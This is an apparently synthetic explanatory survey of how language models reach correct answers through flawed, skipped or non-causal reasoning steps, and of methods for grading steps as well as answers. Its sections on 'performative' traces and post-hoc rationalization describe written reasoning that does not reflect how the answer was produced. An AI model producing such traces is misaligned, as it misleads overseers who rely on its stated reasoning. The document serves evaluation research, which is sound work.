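# Right answers without the intended steps: few-shot prompting and fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning in language models

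## What does it mean to get the right answer without the intended steps?

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To get a model to solve problems that take several steps, developers show it worked solutions and expect it to write its own steps before the answer. These written steps are its reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought and some early papers call a scratchpad. The taught procedure is the sequence of steps shown in the worked solutions. A model can give the right answer even when its trace contains a false step, leaves out a necessary one, departs from the taught procedure, or played no part in producing the answer.

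*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution that reaches the right answer through a false step. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then writes that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", which is meaningless, and that "there are 2 days in a day", which is false. Finally, it multiplies 6 by 2 and gets 12, the correct answer.

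The error is in the second step. Multiplying 6 by 2 is correct, because the question asks about two days, but the reason the model wrote down is false. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with integer answers, so a program can grade a solution by checking whether its final number matches the reference answer. Here the program compares 12 with 12 and passes the solution without checking the sentence about days.

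Uesato and colleagues "lemon-picked" this example, meaning they chose it because it was bad. The model that wrote it had started from examples in a prompt and was then trained further on final answers alone, so its output doesn't show what prompting does by itself.

### Ways of teaching the steps

Few-shot prompting puts a handful of solved problems in the prompt, ahead of the new one. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, describe the model as inferring the task from the demonstrations. A prompt with a single example could look like this:

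```
Problem: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, then sells 9 rolls.
         How many rolls are left?
Steps:   4 × 6 = 24 rolls baked. 24 − 9 = 15 rolls left.
Answer:  15

Problem: A gardener plants 5 rows of 8 bulbs, and 7 bulbs rot.
         How many bulbs survive?
Steps:
```

The text ends with the last "Steps:" and the model continues from there. If the model follows the pattern, it writes 5 × 8 = 40, then 40 − 7 = 33. Uesato and colleagues used five examples in their prompts.

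Supervised fine-tuning turns the same solved problem into training data:

```
Input:   A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, then sells 9 rolls.
         How many rolls are left?
Target:  4 × 6 = 24 rolls baked. 24 − 9 = 15 rolls left. Answer: 15
```

Training changes the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the target. With *x* for the problem and *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on for the tokens of the solution, it raises the sum

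log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) + …

over all the solutions in the training set. Uesato and colleagues had 7,118 of them and stopped after a little more than two passes. A user can then submit the bulb problem alone, with no example in front of it. The prompted model has the taught procedure in its input every time, while the fine-tuned model has only what training left in its weights. Neither arrangement compels the model to carry the procedure out. In both, the steps are text to which the model assigns a high probability, and fine-tuning rewards a close match to the given solution without checking that anything is true.

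Reinforcement learning on final answers needs an answer key but no worked solutions, apart from any in the starting prompt. In Uesato and colleagues' version, the model writes 96 full solutions to each problem, a program discards those with the wrong final answer, and the model trains on solutions that remain. The cycle then repeats. The face-mask solution would pass this filter. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes a major limitation of existing post-training methods as this same emphasis on the final answer at the expense of the steps behind it.

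A reward model is a model that developers train to score solutions. They use it to choose the best of several attempts or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues study two kinds, which both judge a solution after every step but learn from different labels. For an outcome reward model, every step is labeled correct if the final answer is correct and incorrect if it isn't. For a process reward model, human annotators mark the first step with a major mistake. The steps before it are labeled correct, and that step and all later ones are labeled incorrect. Every step of the face-mask solution would therefore be labeled correct for an outcome reward model, but only the first step would be for a process reward model.

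### Four cases

People who complain that a model "skipped the reasoning" may mean any of four things. The baker's problem can illustrate all four, and the answer is 15 in each case.

A necessary step may be missing, as when the model writes "4 × 6 = 24 rolls baked, so 15 are left" without mentioning the 9 rolls sold. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) call a correct answer "hollow convergence" if its trace skips essential steps, asserts conclusions without deriving them or merely restates the question. Among 30,000 outputs from five small models (3 to 14 billion parameters), hollow convergence was rare on GSM8K, at 0.4% to 2.6%, and most common on tests of logic and school science, where a model can often pick the right option from memory. How much work a solution must show is partly a matter of judgment. Two people labelled 300 of the outputs and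 disagreed on 21, always about whether a correct solution was hollow or complete.

A written step may be false, as in "4 × 6 = 25 rolls baked. 25 − 9 = 15 rolls left." Both lines are wrong, but the errors cancel and 15 is the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues give a real case. A bread seller has a target of 120 crates and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, which makes 65. The model adds these up to 55 and subtracts that from 120 to get 65. It then treats 65 as the number of crates sold and subtracts from 120 again, which gives 55, the correct shortfall.

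Cancellation is only one way that unsound working can lead to a right answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the unsound solutions of a 4-billion-parameter model into six types, with a toy example for each. In one example, a solver strikes out the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In another, a solver finds *x* = −5 when *x* is 5, but the required answer is |*x*|. Other types include testing three values of *n* and concluding that a rule holds for all values, and the "miracle steps" of the title, in which the correct expression follows confused working with no derivation. Larger models produce such solutions too. On 32 questions where the small model had been right only by unsound means, the researchers counted 4 such solutions in 29 for GPT-5 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. They had chosen the questions to provoke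 the fault, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary use.

The steps may be valid but follow a different method from the one taught. A model might write, "Nine rolls are one tray and 3 more. Taking away a tray leaves 3 trays, or 18 rolls, and 18 − 3 = 15." Every line is true, but the taught procedure was to multiply first and then subtract the sales from the total. Most mathematics teachers would accept this, though someone who needs uniform working, such as for an audit, might not. Human annotators can also overlook the difference between methods. When Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite a mistaken step, some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution, although the model's earlier steps belonged to a different, valid approach.

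Finally, the steps may look right without having produced the answer. Suppose the model writes the taught solution to the baker's problem word for word, but the problem and its answer were in the text it first trained on, and it would have ended with 15 whatever came before. The written solution would look the same as if the steps had produced the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, warn that a trace can be fluent and consistent yet have no causal connection to the answer. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had already cautioned that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network, out of view. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a small reasoning model whose estimated probability for its answer passed 0.8 at step 2 of a solution, though the trace did not state the answer until step 6. This is consistent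 with the model writing out a derivation after the answer was fixed, but the estimate is a proxy for what goes on inside the network.

Reasoning that contains a false step is easy to confuse with reasoning that played no part in producing the answer, because either way the answer can be called a guess. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) scores the two separately. It uses "lucky guess" for a correct answer with invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and "post-hoc rationalization" for cases where the answer seems to come first and the reasoning is made up to fit it. A careful reader can spot a lucky guess by reading the text, but a well-made rationalization may leave no sign there.

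Three properties distinguish the ways a model can get the right answer without the intended steps. Validity means that each written step follows from what comes before it. Adherence means that the trace follows the taught procedure. Faithfulness means that the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer.

| Case | Validity | Adherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary step is missing | fails at the gap | fails if the taught procedure has that step | open |
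| A written step is false | fails | may hold | open |
| Valid steps, another method | holds | fails | open |
| The steps did not produce the answer | may hold | may hold | fails |

"Open" means that the text does not show whether the trace is faithful. If a model really did compute 25 and then 15, its trace is faithful though invalid, because it accurately records bad arithmetic. A false step alone is therefore weak evidence of unfaithfulness, and a flawless trace is equally weak evidence of faithfulness.

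Actual solutions do not always fit into one row. Mang and colleagues reproduce one in which the model must find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed attempts, the model writes down the correct pair without deriving it, checks it only for *n* = 1, and later makes a calculation error that does not affect the result. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) adds redundant steps to the list of flaws, though these alone do not make a trace invalid.

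Counts by category are therefore somewhat suspect. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a model sort failures in mathematical reasoning and found that half of them fitted more than one category. Native speakers who reviewed a sample agreed with the model almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance) but barely at all on whether a given failure type was present (0.09). Most of that gap closed when the model received the same instructions as the reviewers. Beesetty studied wrong answers, so the findings apply to right answers only by analogy, but there is no obvious reason sorting right answers should be easier.

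### The answer set against the trace

An answer can be right or wrong, and the written reasoning behind it can be sound or unsound, which gives four combinations. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) counted these combinations in solutions from much newer models than the one that wrote about face masks. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for one solution each to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately hard benchmark. Physicists labelled the solutions, two language models labelled them independently through a debate, and the lead author settled the disagreements.

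| | Trace sound | Trace unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 130 | 24 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 83 |

The subject here is the flawed-but-correct solution, which has a right answer but an unsound trace. The table has 24 of these among its 154 correct answers, or about 16%. Uesato and colleagues call this share the trace error rate and use it to compare prompted and fine-tuned models.

The zero follows from how Uesato and colleagues define a trace. They count the final answer as its last step, so a trace that ends in a wrong answer cannot be correct throughout. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) lists apparent exceptions in which the final answer contradicts correct intermediate work, as if the baker's trace had reached 15 and then closed with "Answer: 51", but there the last step is the unsound one. A faulty answer key can also make good work look wrong, and Yeadon and colleagues judged the key defective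 for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. A looser meaning of "sound" would also put traces in the empty cell. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores how a trace is built as an argument from claims, evidence and the links between them, and a trace can score well on that scale and still rest on a false claim.

Most of the 24 flaws are mild. Eight were in exploratory work or were corrected before the end, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these questions asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model argued that an amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency does fall, because the mute adds mass, but the model had argued about the wrong quantity. However, the labelling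 rules did not count an omitted derivation as an error in itself, so some solutions with a missing step may be among the 130.

Outcome-only evaluation cannot separate the 130 from the 24 because it does not use the trace. It gives a score of 1 if the model's final answer equals the reference and 0 if it does not, so any two solutions with the same answer get the same score, whatever their steps. Testing more questions would give a more precise estimate of the top row's total but would not show how that total divides.

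Checking only the final answer can still score well as a detector of bad reasoning. On these 237 solutions, it flags the 83 with wrong answers and raises no false alarms, but it misses all 24 that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues put its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions it flags and the share of sound ones it passes) at 0.888.

The format of the question affects how many solutions reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. A guess is much more likely to be right on a true/false question, where it has an even chance, than on a question with an integer answer. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) examined outputs with a mistake in the answer, the reasoning or both. Among such outputs from one model, Gemma, on one set of true/false questions, about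 96% had the correct answer but wrong reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, a model that makes a small calculation error can still choose the correct option because it is the closest to its result.

A method that reaches the right answer without the intended steps may fail on the next problem. Striking out the sixes correctly reduces 16/64 to 1/4, but it also turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong. Process-level evaluation, which scores the steps as well as the answer, can catch the faulty cancellation on the first fraction. It is less useful for detecting a valid solution by another method, or a perfect trace that did not produce the answer, because in both cases the written steps and the answer are correct. Detecting the other method requires comparing the solution with the taught procedure, and detecting that the trace did not produce the answer requires evidence about the model's computation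 that the text does not contain.

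## How can the steps be graded as well as the answer?

Process-level evaluation has to mark each step as correct or flawed, then turn those marks into a score. Scoring is the easier part, so this section covers it first, assuming the marks are accurate.

### Scoring marked steps

A model solves *N* problems. For each solution *i*, let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of steps and *c*ᵢ the number of correct ones. Let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the trace has at least one flawed step and 0 if it has none. With Σ for the sum over all solutions,

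answer accuracy = Σ*a*ᵢ / *N*

step accuracy = Σ*c*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ

trace error rate = Σ*a*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ*a*ᵢ

The trace error rate estimates the probability P(at least one flawed step | correct answer), where the bar means "given".

The ten solutions below are invented. Models A and B each solve the same five problems in four steps, and the fourth step states the answer.

| Problem | A: flawed steps | A: answer | B: flawed steps | B: answer |
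|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | right | none | right |
| 2 | none | right | step 2 | right |
| 3 | none | right | none | right |
| 4 | none | right | step 3 | right |
| 5 | steps 2, 3 and 4 | wrong | step 4 | wrong |

Both models have an answer accuracy of 4/5, and both wrote three flawed steps out of 20, for a step accuracy of 17/20. But A's trace error rate is 0/4, because all its flawed steps are in the solution it got wrong. B's is 2/4, because two of its four solutions with right answers contain at least one flawed step. Multiplying answer accuracy by the trace error rate gives the share of all solutions that have the right answer but contain a flawed step. For B, this is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or two solutions in five.

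Step accuracy also depends on how the grader treats steps that build on a mistake. On problem 5, A's third and fourth steps may follow correctly from the wrong number in step 2. A grader who checks only whether each step follows from the ones before it would mark one step as flawed, and A's step accuracy would rise to 19/20. A grader who rejects the first major mistake and every step after it would mark three. Both graders would report the same trace error rate.

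One weakness of this measure is that longer traces have more chances to go wrong. If each step is independently flawed with probability *q*, a trace of *n* steps has at least one flaw with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 2%, that probability is about 10% for five steps and 33% for twenty. The measure also gives a slip in a side remark the same weight as a missing proof.

Real models can differ as A and B do. Gull, Safder and colleagues gave eleven models the same 2,250 engineering questions in *ENGTRACE* (2025), a benchmark they have since extended to 2026 models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.988 on final answers and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.987. A program then recalculated the arithmetic each model had written out and flagged a mistake in 0.6% of DeepSeek's responses with correct final answers and 14.3% of Claude's. Claude showed more arithmetic (the program could read 5.3 calculations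 per response, against 3.3 for DeepSeek), but not enough to explain the gap. Most such mistakes are minor, often a wrong last digit.

### Parsing the trace into logic

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a dataset designed so that a program could check every sentence of a trace. Each problem starts as a small set of facts and rules in formal logic. A program turns them into simple English and adds a question about whether some statement is true or false. Models tend to write their steps in the same simple English, so another program can translate each step back into logic and test whether it follows.

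Here is an invented problem in the same style. Every cat is a carnivore, every carnivore is an animal, every cat is a climber, and Rex is a cat. True or false: Rex is an animal. The reference proof goes from cat to carnivore to animal. After "Rex is a cat", a model might write any of these:

| Next step | Valid? | Follows by a single rule? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rex is a carnivore | yes | yes | yes |
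| Rex is an animal | yes | no, it takes two | yes |
| Rex is a climber | yes | yes | no |
| Rex is a plant | no | no | no |

A step is valid if it can be proved from what comes before. Saparov and He call it atomic if applying one rule once is enough to prove it. They call a step misleading if its premises are in the reference proof but its conclusion is not. For example, "Rex is a climber" is true but doesn't bring the model closer to the answer.

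Under these categories, a step is missing exactly when the model has written a valid step that takes more than one rule. A grader can then explicitly decide whether to accept such jumps. In ordinary prose, that decision is a matter of taste, as Oladri and colleagues' two labellers found.

The method works only on very plain language. A typical solution to a word problem leaves facts unstated ("there are 7 days in a week") and phrases its steps in ways that no small grammar covers. If the parser cannot read a sound step, the model loses marks for how it worded the step. The program also checks steps against the rules in the problem, not real-world facts, so given "every cat is a bird" and "Rex is a cat", it would accept that Rex is a bird.

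### Matching the intermediate values

With numerical problems, a grader can check the numbers in the steps and ignore the wording. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates problems in which named people have numerical attributes connected by rules. A rule might be that if one person visits another, the second person's coldness is three times some attribute of the first, minus 9. The generator starts from the question and works backwards, adding rules and facts until the problem is as deep as required. It then applies the rules forwards to compute the answer and every intermediate value.

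To score a trace, Liu and colleagues ask the model to summarize its reasoning at the end. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, extracts the steps from the output, and the grader compares them with the reference. Correct steps earn credit even if the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues call the resulting score process accuracy.

A model can get a step wrong and still answer correctly if a later operation discards the wrong value. Liu and colleagues describe cases in which the answer is max(*a*, *b*) and the model gets *a* wrong, but *b* is right and larger. The same can happen with a minimum. If the answer is the smaller of a product and −69, and the true product is positive, a model that miscalculates the product but keeps it positive still answers −69. If that mistake makes the model miss two of the five reference steps, process accuracy is 0.6 and answer accuracy is 1. Liu and colleagues also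 found right answers from models that had misapplied a rule or reversed a relationship between two people.

The evaluation covered 29 models, the strongest of which date from 2025. On problems with hard logic and hard arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.60% for answer accuracy and 76.35% for process accuracy, while GPT-4o scored 38.80% and 5.12%. Adding three solved examples to the prompt made little difference overall. Averaged over four difficulty settings, GPT-4o's process accuracy rose from 38.03% to 41.05%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 61.69% to 52.14%.

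Process accuracy includes partial credit for solutions with wrong answers, so subtracting it from one does not give the trace error rate. In one setting, GPT-5 mini even scored higher on process (92.93%) than on answers (92.00%). Process and answer accuracy together still give a minimum for the share of right answers that lost process marks. If answer accuracy is *A* and process accuracy is *P*, the right answers have an average process score of at most *P*/*A*, even if the wrong answers earned no process credit. At least 1 − *P*/*A* of the right answers must therefore have lost marks. For DeepSeek-R1, this minimum is 1 − 76.35/92.60, or about 17.5%. A solution can also lose marks because the extraction step misreads its trace, and Liu and colleagues accept that some of these errors are inevitable when steps are long or interleaved.

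Gull and colleagues also generate problems together with their solutions. Engineers wrote 150 templates, each a short Python program that picks realistic quantities, computes the answer, and writes the question and a reference solution. Three experts had to approve every template. The intermediate values in a reference solution are its milestones, and a program searches the model's response for each one, allowing for a difference of up to 0.5% and for different units. A language model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, judges the milestones the program cannot find.

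The arithmetic check, by contrast, needs no reference. It recomputes each calculation it can parse and flags those that are wrong. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300 because the correct value is 0.95263. A domain expert reviewed 189 of its flags and found that 171 were real errors. A model that shows little arithmetic can avoid being flagged, so flag rates are not a fair way to rank models.

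Neither check covers the reasoning between the numbers. The search for milestones doesn't test what a value is supposed to represent or where it appears, so a coincidence counts as a match. Both checks also miss misstated rules. For example, the hydraulic radius of a channel is its cross-sectional area *A* divided by its wetted perimeter *P*. Gull and colleagues took a correct solution and changed one line to read *R* = *P*/*A* = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m. The formula is inverted, but the numbers are still those for *A*/*P*, so every value matches and the arithmetic is right. They planted 60 misstatements of this type, and their automatic checks caught none.

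### When the model uses another valid method

In the baker's problem, the reference values are 24 rolls baked and 15 left. A solver who subtracts a whole tray and then 3 more rolls writes 18 and 15, but never 24. A strict match gives this solution 1/2, the same score as a solution that gives 15 with no working.

Gull and colleagues report a real case in which a question gives a fluid's velocity components, *u* = −*xy* and *v* = *x*² − 2*y*², and asks for the vorticity, ∂*v*/∂*x* − ∂*u*/∂*y*, at the point (1.3, 1.1). The reference solution evaluates the two derivatives at that point, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts to get 3.9. The model subtracted first, 2*x* − (−*x*) = 3*x*, and then evaluated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. The model's method is correct and arguably neater, but it scores 1/3 because it reaches only one of the three milestones.

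A score of 1/3 is reasonable as a measure of adherence, because the model did depart from the reference method, but it is wrong as a measure of validity. The same distinction applies to the reference graphs in STREET, a benchmark that also compares which steps feed into which.

One remedy is to drop the milestones that a solution's method does not need. The vorticity solution then scores 1/1. Gull and colleagues tested how well their language-model grader could decide which milestones were unnecessary. They multiplied 88 milestone values by 1.37, so that the solutions no longer contained them, and had the grader judge the solutions against the altered values. It never marked an altered value as reached, but it marked 22 of the 88 as unnecessary. They therefore give credit only for milestones reached. This can penalize unusual methods. When experts reviewed milestones ruled missing, they found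 in 33 of 96 readings that the solution's method had not needed the milestone.

The choice of scoring method can change a comparison between models. When only the matching program did the scoring, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash differed significantly in how many milestones they stated. The difference was no longer significant once unneeded milestones were excluded, because it had come from how closely each model followed the reference method.

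Another remedy is to write several reference solutions and score the model against the one it matches best. If route *r* has the set of values *M*ᵣ and the model states the set *S*, the score is the largest value of |*S* ∩ *M*ᵣ| / |*M*ᵣ| over all routes. Adding the route 18, 15 to the baker's problem raises the second solver's score from 1/2 to 1. Extra routes never lower a score, but they give a confused solution more chances to match, and nobody can list every valid route in advance.

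Liu and colleagues are more lenient. If a model takes a different path and gets the right answer, they count the whole process as correct. Their generator allows more than one valid path and guarantees that no two paths contradict each other, and they saw a few models find a shorter one. The rule is safe only if the grader can tell a different path from a faulty one. Otherwise, faulty steps will be marked correct whenever the answer is right.

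### Human annotators

A human reader can follow an unfamiliar method and notice an inverted formula, so researchers usually check automatic graders against human grades. Uesato and colleagues relied on human annotators from the start. Gull and colleagues had five models answer 60 questions each and gave the 300 responses to fifteen engineers, three for each branch of engineering. The engineers labelled every step, every milestone and the final answer without knowing which model had written each response.

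The engineers agreed well but not perfectly. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.966 for final answers and 0.781 for steps. When the same engineer labelled the same response twice, agreement was 0.828, so some of the disagreement between engineers probably reflects each person's own inconsistency. The work was also slow, because the engineers had to write a reason for each of 1,042 "incorrect" labels and then resolve their disagreements on 255 steps.

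Asking for a single verdict on the reasoning would have been quicker but much less useful, because the engineers almost always called a response sound if its answer was right and unsound if it was wrong. The answer may have swayed them, or the flaws behind right answers may have been too small to matter, since 175 of the 178 flaws they found in those responses were slips in calculation.

Untrained readers are worse at grading steps. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), 195 paid participants graded solutions to grade-school problems. They correctly marked down 74.5% of the solutions that had a right answer but flawed reasoning, but did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step.

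### Language models as graders

Reading thousands of traces by hand is impractical, so most researchers use a model to grade the steps. They can prompt a general language model to judge them, or use a process reward model, which scores each step. With a process reward model, a common rule is to reject the solution if any step scores below 0.5.

The engineers' labels make it possible to measure a grader's precision (the share of flagged steps that are really wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that it flags). Within correct answers, Gull and colleagues' language-model judge flagged 15 steps that the arithmetic check had passed, and 7 of them were real errors. With so few flags, the true precision could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. Together, the judge and the arithmetic check found about 64 of the 178 wrong steps, a recall of 0.36. The check alone now has a higher recall, 0.427,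 because the joint figure uses flags recorded in an earlier run, but it still misses more than half of the wrong steps. The best of three process reward models had a precision of 0.246 within correct answers, so about three in four of its flags were false alarms.

How well language models catch a faulty step depends heavily on the type of error. Gull and colleagues showed four models single steps with a planted error, along with the same steps untouched. The models each caught between 43 and 52 of 60 altered digits, but only between 8 and 22 of 60 misstated rules. They never flagged an untouched step, so their only mistakes in this test were missed errors.

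Sun and colleagues designed their study around solutions with a right answer and bad reasoning. They took problems and correct solutions from three mathematics collections and altered them in one of four ways: they removed a fact from the question that the solution relied on, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a language model rewrite the solution as a circular argument with confident phrases but no calculation. They checked the results by hand, which left 1,001 cases. As controls, they used 861 sound solutions and 861 with both bad reasoning and a wrong answer.

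The graders were three process reward models, a model called Jev that scores a solution as a whole, nine general reasoning models, and the 195 people. The table shows the share that each group graded correctly. The people saw only the easier problems, so their row is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Graders | Sound solution | Flawed, wrong answer | Flawed, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
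| Three process reward models and Jev | 79.3–89.8% | 69.5–93.8% | 41.6–67.8% |
| Nine reasoning models | 90.5–96.6% | 97.4–99.9% | 25.2–83.4% |
| 195 people | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

The controls are needed because a grader that rejected everything would score 100% on flawed solutions. The general models have improved with time. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of the flawed solutions with right answers, GPT-5 caught 51.6% and Claude Fable 5 caught 83.4%. Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself.

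Deleted steps were the hardest to detect. The three process reward models and Jev detected between 18% and 49% of them, compared with 74% to 91% of the circular arguments. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stops after 20, and stops again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution shows that 40 miles remain after the first stop and then gives the distance between stops as 25 miles. DeepSeek-R1 detected that the subtraction of 15 was missing but gave full marks, on the grounds that the student must have done it "internally".

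Part of the low score on deleted steps may reflect a disagreement about standards. Many teachers would accept Henry's solution, and although the rubric mentions "logical leaps", none of the six worked examples in the grading instructions shows a missing step. Such a disagreement does not explain the results on shuffled solutions, because one of the examples shows steps out of order and several reasoning models still struggled with that fault.

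Sun and colleagues think that the right answer misleads the graders. Many of the models solved the problem first, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked the flaw or gave a false justification for it. To test this, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer without changing the reasoning. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed to rejections. The new answer no longer matches the working, which gives a careful grader one more reason to object, but these solutions already deserved rejection when the models accepted them with the right answer.

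Process reward models should be less prone to this, since developers train them on steps. The way many of them get their training labels may be one reason they still have the problem. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model continue the solution many times from a given step and label the step with the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A capable model can fill a gap or repair a mistake as it continues, so a bad step can get a good label. Sun and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it.

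### What grader errors do to the trace error rate

Suppose a grader catches a share *s* of the flawed solutions among right answers and wrongly rejects a share *w* of the sound ones. If the true trace error rate is *e*, the grader will report

*m* = *se* + *w*(1 − *e*)

One of the process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, flagged 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers, but also 20.7% of sound ones. If 16 of 100 right answers had flawed solutions, roughly the rate that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics, the model would flag about 11 of those 16 and about 17 of the 84 sound solutions. The measured rate of flawed solutions would be 28% instead of 16%, and most of the flags would be wrong. A grader can therefore score respectably on a balanced test but have poor precision among right answers, where flawed solutions are the minority.

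Anyone who knows *s* and *w* can calculate the true rate from the reported one: *e* = (*m* − *w*)/(*s* − *w*). The figures above give 16%. But *s* depends on the type of flaw. The same reward model caught 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps. If all the flaws were missing steps, a reported rate of 28% would imply a true rate of about 27%. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on how closely the flaws in the test set match those in the traces being graded.

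## Do few-shot models follow taught steps less than fine-tuned models?

Three studies from 2022 and 2023 scored both the answers and the steps of few-shot and fine-tuned models. In several of their comparisons, the fine-tuned model followed the taught steps more closely. But none scored the steps of the same model taught both ways, so something other than the teaching method may explain the difference. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, and the scores are now only of historical interest.

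### Matching a reference graph

Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *STREET*, asked models to write each solution as a reasoning graph, which records what every step states and which earlier statements it uses. Here is one of their GSM8K problems, reworded:

```
(1) Natalia sells 48 clips in April.
(2) In May she sells half as many.
(3) How many does she sell in all?

(1) & (2)        ->  (4) 48/2 = 24 clips in May
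(1) & (3) & (4)  ->  (5) 48 + 24 = 72 clips in all
(3) & (5)        ->  (6) The answer is 72
```

Each numbered statement is a node, and an arrow runs from each statement to every step that uses it. This graph has six nodes and seven arrows.

Graph accuracy is 1 if the model's graph matches the reference throughout and 0 if it does not. Graph similarity gives partial credit:

similarity = 1 − *d* / max(*s*ₘ, *s*ᵣ)

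Here *d* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one graph into the other, and *s*ₘ and *s*ᵣ are the total numbers of nodes and arrows in the model's graph and the reference graph. Both scores are 0 if the final answer is wrong.

Like a count of milestones, similarity and graph accuracy measure adherence much better than validity. Suppose a model writes every step of Natalia's problem correctly but doesn't cite statement (1) in step (5). One arrow is missing from a graph of size 13, so similarity is 1 − 1/13, or 0.92, and graph accuracy is 0. Suppose instead that the model does the sum in one step, "48 + 48/2 = 72 clips in all". Turning the reference into this graph takes six edits: deleting node (4) and its three arrows, adding an arrow from (2), and changing the text of the sum. Similarity falls to 0.54, although the solution is correct.

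Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, separately on each of five tasks. They compared it with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was given at most five examples in its prompt. The most relevant tasks here are GSM8K, ARC and SCONE. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions. In SCONE, the model must track how a series of instructions changes a small world, such as a row of beakers.

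| Task and model | Right answers | Matching graphs | Matching graphs per right answer | Similarity per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, fine-tuned T5 | 93.5% | 17.1% | 18.3% | 47% |
| ARC, few-shot GPT-3 | 72.9% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 21% |
| SCONE, fine-tuned T5 | 69.6% | 60.0% | 86% | 96% |
| SCONE, few-shot GPT-3 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 52% | 83% |
| GSM8K, fine-tuned T5 | 10.4% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 52% |
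| GSM8K, few-shot GPT-3 | 34.8% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 46% |

The two "per right answer" columns divide the published scores by answer accuracy, which works because a wrong answer scores 0 on both graph measures. For the same reason, the published figures of 17.1% and 60.0% are shares of all questions, though the paper describes them as shares of the correct answers. This error hardly matters on ARC, where T5 answered nearly every question correctly. On SCONE, it makes the fine-tuned model look much less faithful to the reference than it was, at 60% instead of 86%.

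ARC gives the clearest evidence that GPT-3, the few-shot model, followed the taught steps less than the fine-tuned T5. GPT-3 chose the right option in almost three-quarters of the questions, but only about one in 43 of its right answers matched the reference graph, compared with one in five or six for T5. A failed match does not always mean the reasoning was wrong. In one ARC question, the reference conclusion that the sun rises and sets once a day rests on three statements, one of which is that a sunset is a kind of event. A model that leaves out that statement fails the match, though few readers would need it stated.

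SCONE is a poor test of the prompted model because the model got almost everything wrong. In a sample of its wrong outputs, about 83% had a false conclusion in the first step. T5's high match rate is also partly due to the task. The SCONE answer is the final state of every object, which the grader reads off the intermediate nodes, so a right answer leaves less room for wrong steps than it does on ARC.

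On GSM8K, GPT-3 had more than three times as many right answers as T5, but both had a graph accuracy of 0.7%. T5 therefore did better per right answer, but 0.7% is at most seven test questions, because the benchmark contains only 1,030 GSM8K questions across training, development and testing. The similarity scores are a little more informative, and they are close. On AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, graph accuracy rounded to 0.0% for both models. The few-shot model did better on average similarity per right answer, with about 13% for GPT-3 and 3% for T5.

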